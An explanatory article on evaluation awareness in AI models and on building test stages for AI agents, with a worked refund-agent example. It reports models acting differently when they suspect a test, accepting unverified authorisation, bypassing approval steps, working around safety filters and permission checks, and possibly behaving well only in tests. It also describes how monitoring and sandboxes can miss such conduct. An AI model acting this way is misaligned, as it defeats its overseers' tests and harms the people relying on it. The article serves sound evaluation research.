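Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, note that a model that recognises a test may try to pass it, or may comply more readily with a harmful request because no real harm seems possible. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that a request was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the request was testing its limits. An average over both kinds of test could show almost no effect from recognising a test, even if individual results were badly biased.

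This may help explain why experiments on written reasoning disagree. When the researchers inserted sentences about being tested into Qwen's reasoning, 10 of 11 insertions shifted compliance in the direction they predicted. Yet Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (summarised in Jonnalagadda, 2026) found that adding or removing such sentences had little effect on open models.

Anthropic measures how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by running the same scenarios with and without the model's internal signal for that recognition. To find the signal, its researchers record the model's activity on prompts that involve a related idea, such as an agent that behaves differently when observed, and on matched prompts that don't. The difference between the two sets of recordings is a direction in the model's internal activity, which they suppress during the test to see whether misbehaviour rises.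 Simply comparing the tests a model recognised with those it didn't wouldn't isolate the effect, because the recognised ones tend to be stranger and more extreme.

They did this for Mythos 5 with three such directions in 200 scenarios, which were chosen partly because the model had often mentioned a test in them. Suppressing the direction for behaving differently when observed made the model mention tests significantly less and misbehave significantly more. The largest increases were in accepting claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify and in bypassing approval steps. The other two directions had smaller and less consistent effects. In the most affected transcripts, the model often reasoned that there was a problem but went ahead anyway.

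Anthropic calls the increases in misbehaviour modest. It also suppressed five unrelated directions as controls, and some of these suppressions changed misbehaviour by comparable amounts, so part of the increases may come from disturbing the model in any way. The direction linked to test awareness may also represent other things, such as general caution about oversight. But its suppression was weak and probably incomplete, so the experiment could also have understated the effect.

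Researchers can check the method on a model whose true behaviour is known. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add a certain kind of annotation to its code more often in tests than in deployment. When they suppressed a direction taken from the model before this training, the trained model behaved in tests as it did in deployment. This shows that the method can work, although a habit trained in on purpose may be easier to remove than one that arose by itself.

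A null result is harder to interpret. If suppressing a direction doesn't change the model's behavior, the model's recognition of the test may be harmless, or the researchers may have suppressed a signal that only accompanies recognition. In a small Llama model, *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* found a direction that identified test-like framing with a score of 0.81 but did not cause the model to underperform.

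Individual cases are also mixed. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes transcripts in which the model behaved well and its internal activity indicated that it thought it was being tested, though its reasoning never mentioned this. In others, it apparently recognised a test and took an unauthorised action anyway. Anthropic found these cases by searching transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

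Developers sometimes decide that a test is no longer informative. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic says it withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested and the company did not trust the model's behaviour to be representative.

### Making tests more realistic

Removing details from a sandbox doesn't necessarily keep an agent from recognizing a test. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI describes an agent that inferred from its surroundings that it was being tested, and warns that an unnaturally empty environment can also be a sign of a test.

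*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to make the auditing tool Petri, in which one model plays both the users and tools, more realistic. In critique refinement, the auditing model drafts its next message or tool result, and a copy of the model under test criticises whatever looks artificial. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy chooses the version that looks more like real use. The main experiments used four drafts at every turn, with two rounds of criticism each.

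The other technique, DISH, runs the model inside the program it would use in deployment, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tool descriptions are real.

To score realism, the researchers gave a copy of the tested model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The real transcripts were 20 public chats and 20 coding sessions. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the copy chose the audit transcript, so 50% would mean that it could not tell the two apart.

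| Model | Standard audit | With critique refinement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

In a separate set of coding audits, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Using both techniques raised GPT-5.5's win rate to 9%. The gains from DISH alone on the other three models were not statistically significant.

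These are clear improvements, but most audits still lose the comparison. This could be partly because audits involve dramatic events and ordinary coding sessions don't. To test this, Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Even with the same task, neither technique alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so the simulated surroundings must still look artificial.

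The task also affects whether a system suspects a test. For Mythos 5, every measure of awareness rose as the scenario became more suspicious, and *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that in open models the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario. There is therefore a limit to how much a developer can reduce awareness by improving only the tool results.

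Making audits more realistic also has drawbacks. Critique refinement pulled audits away from the behaviour they were meant to test, especially for GPT-5.5, where the score for staying on the subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Using a similar amount of computing for longer audits with more attempts uncovered more worrying behaviour, but the conversations were less realistic. Giving up realism in this way makes sense in a stress test, but works poorly for estimating how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

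### What a judge's preference does not establish

A win rate measures what a model can tell when asked to compare two transcripts. A single transcript is harder to judge. If the judge's impressions of realism followed two bell curves of equal width, a win rate of 26% would correspond to labelling about 68% of single transcripts correctly. Ahlqvist and colleagues regard the win rate as probably close to an upper bound on awareness, and unprompted remarks about testing as a lower bound. The two measures can also change independently, since DISH raised the win rate without reducing the remarks.

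The same model criticised the drafts, chose between them and judged the finished audits. The audits may therefore have improved partly by suiting that model's preferences, just as a system tuned on a simulator can come to depend on the simulator's flaws. The researchers checked their measure of unprompted remarks against human annotations, but they did not check the win rate this way. Having people or an unrelated model judge the pairs would help test whether this happened.

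A more realistic audit also doesn't show how awareness of being tested affected the earlier results. Critique refinement increased worrying behaviour in three of the models and reduced it in GPT-5.5, but it also changed the scenarios. It replaced blunt requests with subtler ones inside routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with these more often. GPT-5.5 had mostly lost marks for drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits rarely created situations that could lead to them. To isolate the effect of recognising the test, researchers have to keep the scenario fixed.

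### The opportunities that a safe test withholds

Some AI safety researchers argue that no test, however realistic, can be identical to deployment. A developer testing a model it doesn't yet trust has to make sure that the model can't do serious harm. A useful deployment gives the model real powers, such as moving money or changing live software, and some of those can do harm. A harmful action would therefore work in deployment but not in a test. A model that could detect this difference might behave well in every test and badly in the deployments that matter most.

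The argument proves that a difference exists, but not that a model can detect it. A simulated bank transfer and a real one may look identical until after the agent has acted. Whether today's models can tell them apart is an empirical question, and the concern applies only if a model that could tell would also act differently. The empirical question is hard to settle before release. Developers can check whether a model treats a mock test and a mock deployment differently, but both must be safe, so the comparison leaves out the difference between a safe setting and one where actions can do harm.

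Using real past contexts addresses part of the argument by removing artificial wording and implausible tasks, and OpenAI's replays show how much this helps in ordinary conversations. But past contexts can't include opportunities that no earlier model had, and Anthropic notes in the Sonnet 5 system card that some high-stakes situations may have no real transcript to build on. A replayed agent's tools must also be simulated or restricted, so its harmful actions still have no real effect.

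Limited live exposure, which gives the model some real powers, can reveal behaviour that tests missed, as OpenAI's monitored staff trial of its long-running model did. As with freeway closures, how much a clean record shows depends on how many dangerous opportunities it includes. If one task in 100,000 offers a serious opportunity, a trial of a million tasks includes about ten. Even if the model misuses none of them, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows a misuse rate of up to 26% of such opportunities. And if an employee approves every payment during the trial, the trial provides little evidence about how the model would handle payments it could make without approval. The developer can avoid this problem by keeping the approval step after release, but that makes the agent slower and less useful.

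Monitoring after release is the only one of these replies that observes the deployment itself. Anthropic tried a smaller version of the same idea by monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, and caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In all of these cases, the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. But monitoring finds a harmful action only once the model has attempted it. If a monitor catches each attempt independently with probability s, the first one it catches will on average be attempt number 1/s, or the fifth if s is 20%. That may be tolerable for wrong refunds, which a company can reverse, but not for irreversible harm.

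Anthropic also points out that its earlier models have behaved in deployment broadly as its tests led it to expect. This is reasonable evidence about how a similar new model will usually behave, but weaker evidence about extreme situations, which the earlier models rarely encountered.

Anthropic also speculates that real emergencies may be so strange that a model would suspect a test there too. If so, its behaviour when it suspects a test would be representative of its behaviour in real emergencies. The company can't check this because it has no reliable source of comparable real transcripts. If it is true, a model might cause real harm because it believed the situation was simulated. Anthropic now tests for this by measuring how often a model takes seriously harmful actions after concluding that its situation is simulated. Mythos 5.1 did so significantly less often than Mythos 5.

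## How should a developer choose, check and maintain the stages?

A developer should start from the decision a stage has to inform, and build only as much of the stage as that decision needs. For example, an invented online shop gets 50,000 refund requests a month (all numbers here are illustrative). Its customer-service agent decides them, but staff must approve any refund above $20. The shop now wants to let a new version of the agent, version 7, issue refunds of up to $100 without approval.

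### State the decision and the tolerable error

The shop writes down what would justify the higher limit. Version 7 must make fewer mistakes than version 6, decide no more than 2% of requests wrongly, and never pay anyone who hasn't passed the identity check. For the comparison with version 6, the tests only need to rank the two versions correctly, but for the 2% limit they need to measure the error rate accurately. Paying an impostor should be so rare that the shop has to look for it with hostile tests.

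Refusing a customer who is entitled to a refund also counts as a mistake, because otherwise an agent that refused everybody would get a perfect score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends testing both cases where the agent should act and cases where it shouldn't. Its sample refund test checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid no more than $100 and sent a confirmation, and that the database shows the refund. The article also suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. That is enough to find large faults, but an agent with an error rate of about 6% could still complete 50 tasks without a mistake.

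### Rank the differences before building

Next, the shop lists how a sandbox would differ from the live service and roughly estimates how much each difference would matter.

| Difference | Requests affected | Extra mistakes among them | Cost of a mistake | Cost per 1,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudsters try new tricks | 0.1% | 20 points | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| The payment server pays but replies late | 2% | 30 points | $40 | $240 |
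| Customers write short, vague messages | 60% | 0.5 points | $40 | $120 |
| Customers attach photographs | 10% | 1 point | $40 | $40 |
| The web pages look different | 100% | none | $40 | $0 |

Fraud affects the fewest requests but costs the most, because a fraudster who finds a trick that works will repeat it.

The estimates can come from logs and from short experiments that change one thing at a time. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes this approach for a robot boat that collects floating waste. Modelling the boat's motor response more accurately helped more than refining the simulated sensor noise. The researchers warn that priorities may differ for other tasks, but they recommend finding them the same way.

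The shop therefore builds a mock payment server that sometimes makes a payment but replies late, simulated customers who write like real ones, and a set of hostile conversations. It leaves photographs for later and doesn't copy the web pages, because the agent never sees them. NASA's handbook gives the general reason for leaving things out: extra detail adds cost and complexity, and unnecessary detail distracts from the analysis.

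The shop should also set aside engineering time for connecting the sandbox to the agent. At Nubank, Alcobaça and colleagues spent most of their engineering effort on this, because tool formats, logins and simulator profiles had to keep matching the live service. The work also exposed some simple faults, including a server that lacked the component for reading the model's tool calls.

### Test the sandbox on versions with known results

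The shop has live results for six earlier versions, two of which it withdrew. It holds back version 5 and runs the other five in the sandbox, each on requests from the months when it was live.

| Version | Live mistakes | First sandbox | Improved sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 (withdrawn) | 7.5% | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
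| 5 (withdrawn) | 5.8% | held back | 4.4% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The first sandbox ranks the four successful versions in the correct order. The problem shows up only with version 3, which was the worst version in live service but beats two of the successful ones in the sandbox. The engineers find that version 3 paid some customers again when they wrote back the next day. The sandbox missed this because it reset its database after every conversation, so no simulated customer ever came back.

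Once the engineers add returning customers, version 3's mistake rate in the sandbox rises to 6.1%. They made the change to reproduce that failure, so the rise isn't independent evidence that the sandbox is now accurate. Version 5 is a fairer test, and the improved sandbox correctly ranks it second worst. The sandbox still understates every version's mistake rate, giving 75 to 81% of the live figure.

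A past-version test also needs a simple rule for comparison. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) had a language model play the customers in 67 past tests of marketing material at a large online retailer. The simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 70% of them, compared with 57% for always guessing that the new material would do better. Even a second run of the real test would have agreed with the first only about 69% of the time, because many of the effects were small compared with the noise.

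When Hut and Masoero sorted the outcomes into "launch", "harmful" and "inconclusive", the simulation matched the real test 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The standard error was 6 points, so this is weak evidence of skill, and they conclude that the uncalibrated simulator isn't yet useful for launch decisions. The simulated customers also reacted far too strongly. Calibrating them on behaviour recorded before each test cut the squared error in the predicted effects about 77-fold in the 16 tests where the researchers tried it. The shop's predictions need to beat the simple rule that each version will make as many mistakes as the one before it.

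### Fix the gates, then widen one thing at a time

The shop sets its gates before it runs version 7. Since the sandbox may find only 75% of live mistakes, the shop lowers the 2% limit to 1.5% in the sandbox and requires the whole 95% interval to be below that. Version 7 gets 55 of 5,000 requests wrong, or 1.1% (interval 0.8 to 1.4%), so it passes. It also handles 300 hostile conversations without paying an impostor. This puts an upper limit of about 1% on the success rate of similar tricks, but it doesn't cover tricks the testers didn't think of.

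Alcobaça and colleagues add two useful rules. They keep the simulator unchanged while comparing candidates with the existing agent, and they rescore the existing agent with any new grader they introduce.

The shop decides to stop the live trial if the agent makes even one payment to an unverified person, or if a statistical test that allows for repeated checks indicates that the mistake rate is above 2%. The shop can raise the refund limit only when the whole confidence interval for the mistake rate is below 2%. The payment system enforces the refund limit and a cap on the daily total, so a fault in the agent can't override them.

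The agent's permissions and its share of requests determine how much money the shop can lose. With 5% of requests and the old $20 limit, the most it can lose in a month is $50,000, from 2,500 unjustified refunds of $20. With every request and a $100 limit, it can lose $5 million. The shop first increases version 7's share in steps at the old limit, then tries the $100 limit, again on 5% of requests. If it changed both at once and mistakes increased, it couldn't tell whether the heavier load or the larger refunds had caused the increase. Larger refunds may also attract more determined fraudsters, so a clean record with the $20 limit is weak evidence that the agent will handle the $100 limit well.

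### Compare forecasts with outcomes

Before the trial, the shop records a forecast. It divides version 7's sandbox error rate of 1.1% by the typical sandbox-to-live ratio of 0.77, which gives a live rate of 1.4%, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 1.9%. After a month, 43 of 2,500 decisions are wrong, or 1.7%. This is within the forecast range, but the interval around the live rate, 1.3 to 2.3%, includes the 2% threshold, so version 7 has neither passed nor failed. If the rate stays at 1.7%, the shop will need at least 8,400 decisions in all to show that it is below 2%. It raises version 7's share to 15% for another month and keeps the refund limit unchanged.

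One good forecast could be luck, but a record of several will show whether the ratio of 0.77 is stable. Engineers should also check whether the sandbox could have produced each live mistake. If it couldn't, they have found another way the sandbox differs from live use.

### Recheck after changes, and keep some tests back

When the shop changes the agent, for example by giving it a new prompt, it reruns its sandbox tests. When the customers or the environment change, for example because of a Christmas sale or a new payment provider, it also has to recheck the sandbox itself, because the ratio of 0.77 was measured under the old conditions.

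An inexpensive safeguard is to keep version 6 unchanged, run it in the sandbox every month and keep sending it a small share of live requests. If its sandbox score moves by more than chance would explain, something in the sandbox has changed, such as the model that plays the customers. If only its live rate moves, the customers or the live systems have probably changed. Anthropic also recommends continuing to run a set of tests once an agent passes it nearly every time, to catch any decline.

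To detect overfitting to the sandbox's conversations, the shop keeps another 1,000 that the engineers never see and uses them once per release. If someone reads the failures to fix them, those conversations join the development set and the shop replaces them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for physical machines, likewise says that trials used to select a robot's policy can't also certify it.

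### When another stage pays

Whether the shop should run the live trial at all depends on its expected gain:

p·d·(L − ℓ) − (1 − p)·f·A − C

Here p is the chance that a version entering the stage has a serious fault, and d is the chance that the stage detects it. L is the loss if the fault reaches full deployment, and ℓ is the loss if the stage catches it. The false-alarm rate for good versions is f, each false alarm costs A, and running the stage costs C.

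Suppose that p is 5% and d is 60%. A serious fault would cost $2 million in deployment, equal to 20,000 unjustified refunds of $100, but $50,000 in the trial. The trial costs $15,000 to run, and 10% of good versions cause a false alarm that costs $20,000 to investigate. The gain is

0.05 × 0.60 × $1,950,000 − 0.95 × 0.10 × $20,000 − $15,000 = $41,600

The trial would break even if p were about 1.5%.

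Only faults that earlier stages missed count towards p. If 5% of versions have a serious fault before they enter the sandbox, and the sandbox catches 80% of these, only about 1% of the versions that reach the trial are faulty. The trial then loses about $4,800 on average. Estimating p from all the faults that engineers introduce would wrongly count savings from the sandbox as savings from the trial.

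The detection rate also has to be the share of the remaining faults that the new stage would catch. A second simulator that shares the first one's flaws might catch 60% of all faults but only 10% of those the first one missed. Even with p at 5%, adding it would lose about $7,150 per version. A new stage is therefore most valuable when it can reveal a different kind of fault.

A trial also delays any savings from deployment. If version 7 would save the shop $20,000 a month, a month-long trial has an expected gain of $21,600 instead of $41,600. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), which applies decision analysis to safety-critical uses of complex models, similarly counts the benefits of a new system and the risks of existing practice. Expected gain is a poor guide when a company couldn't survive the possible loss. A small shop that a $2 million loss would bankrupt may sensibly pay for a trial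 even if its expected gain is slightly negative.

### What standards for simulation require

Standards for spacecraft and medical device simulations follow a similar logic. Engineers need more evidence that a simulation is accurate when a decision depends more heavily on it, and when a wrong decision would have worse consequences. ASME V&V 40, a 2018 medical device standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, calls this combination of influence and consequence "model risk".

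*In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains that users of the standard first state the question, the simulation's exact role in answering it, and what other evidence there will be. The model risk then determines how thoroughly they check the software, compare the model with measurements, and examine whether those measurements are relevant to the intended use.

In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) used one simulation for two purposes. It was the only evidence on whether extra screw holes would weaken a plate for broken ribs, and it supplemented laboratory tests of new plate shapes. The possible harm to patients was the same in both uses, but the first had a higher model risk because it relied more on the simulation. For the new shapes, Park and Lee accepted errors of up to 10%.

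The simulation predicted that the extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2%, but Park and Lee didn't test a plate with those holes. Under V&V 40, the user judges whether the evidence is enough. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes the standard as a framework for engineering judgement and not a quantitative method.

NASA's standard puts influence and consequence on a five-by-five grid. Projects in the red zone are clear candidates for meeting every requirement. In the yellow zone, managers decide with NASA's technical authority how fully the requirements apply, and in the green zone there is no pressing need to meet them. If the shop relied mainly on its sandbox to approve $100 refunds for everyone, a mistake could cost millions, and the decision would probably be red. Using the same sandbox to approve a trial that can lose at most $50,000 would probably be yellow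 or green. A smaller next step therefore requires less evidence from the sandbox.

The standard also grades the evidence for a model from 0 to 4. Level 4 for validation requires all the model's outputs to agree with the real system across its full range of operation in its real environment. The shop can't reach level 4 for version 7 before release. Its tests on earlier versions are closer to level 2, which requires agreement with a sufficiently similar system.

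The shop's procedure follows these standards in stating the use first and matching the evidence to the stakes. The shop has to recheck its sandbox more often because its agent and customers change from month to month. An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a bone plate bends the same way in or out of a test rig. NASA's handbook applies the standard to AI models that predict how a real system will respond, but describes it as less applicable to chatbots. The sandbox makes such predictions, so the standard's central idea applies to it even though the agent inside it is a chatbot.

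### More realism or earlier exposure

Developers disagree about whether to build more realistic proxies or reach real users sooner. In Increment's *Center stage* (2017), the engineer Alice Goldfuss argues for realistic staging. Automated tests depend on the foresight of the people who write them, who are often the most eager to release the code. A staging environment with the same hardware, settings and monitoring as the live service can reveal interactions that nobody wrote a test for.

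*Perspectives on Sim2Real Transfer for Robotics* (2020) records a similar debate among roboticists about whether there is any alternative to accurate simulation. Dieter Fox and Karen Liu argued that there isn't, because a robot trained in an imprecise simulator has to unlearn much of what it learned, and such a simulator works for only some tasks. Anca Dragan and Shuran Song replied that robots must learn to work with people without simulating a whole human brain, so they may not need detailed physics either.

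*Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) supports using a simpler simulator. The researchers trained navigation programs for a four-legged robot, some with detailed leg physics and some in a simulator that just moved the robot to its next position. In an office lobby, the program from the simple simulator completed all five routes, while those trained with detailed physics succeeded 20 to 60% of the time. The simple simulator ran faster, which gave the program more practice, and had fewer physics errors for the program to exploit.

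The experiment covered only five routes, and the detailed simulator couldn't copy the robot's own leg controller, which the manufacturer keeps secret. The experiment also concerned training, and a tester who wants to know whether the robot will trip still needs to simulate its legs. But more detail can make a test worse as well because, as Viceconti and colleagues note, complex models usually need more inputs, some of them very uncertain.

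The case for early exposure to real users starts with the fact that a test environment will never be identical to the live service. DevOpsDays' *All The World's A Staging Server*, a summary of a conference talk, calls staging "a lie" for this reason and adds that trying to copy the live service is often prohibitively expensive. Majors, in *Testing in Production*, argues that every release is a test on real users, whether or not engineers admit it.

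The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Majors wants engineers to keep catching easy faults before release, and Goldfuss leaves real traffic and user behaviour to a partial rollout. They still disagree about where to spend the next dollar, which depends largely on how much a serious fault would cost. Suppose a $100,000 improvement to the shop's sandbox would catch another 10% of serious faults, none of which a later stage would catch. If each release has a 5% chance of a serious fault that costs $2 million, the improvement saves an average of 0.05 × 0.10 × $2 million, or $10,000, per release and pays for itself after ten releases. If the fault cost $20 million, the improvement would pay for itself after one.

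Early exposure also works only if the harm shows up quickly and the developer can reverse it. A wrong $20 refund meets both conditions, so the shop should move to a small live trial soon instead of spending months perfecting its simulated customers. If the agent gives a customer's address to a stalker, the shop may not find out for weeks and can't undo it. The shop should therefore spend money first on making the identity checks and hostile conversations realistic.
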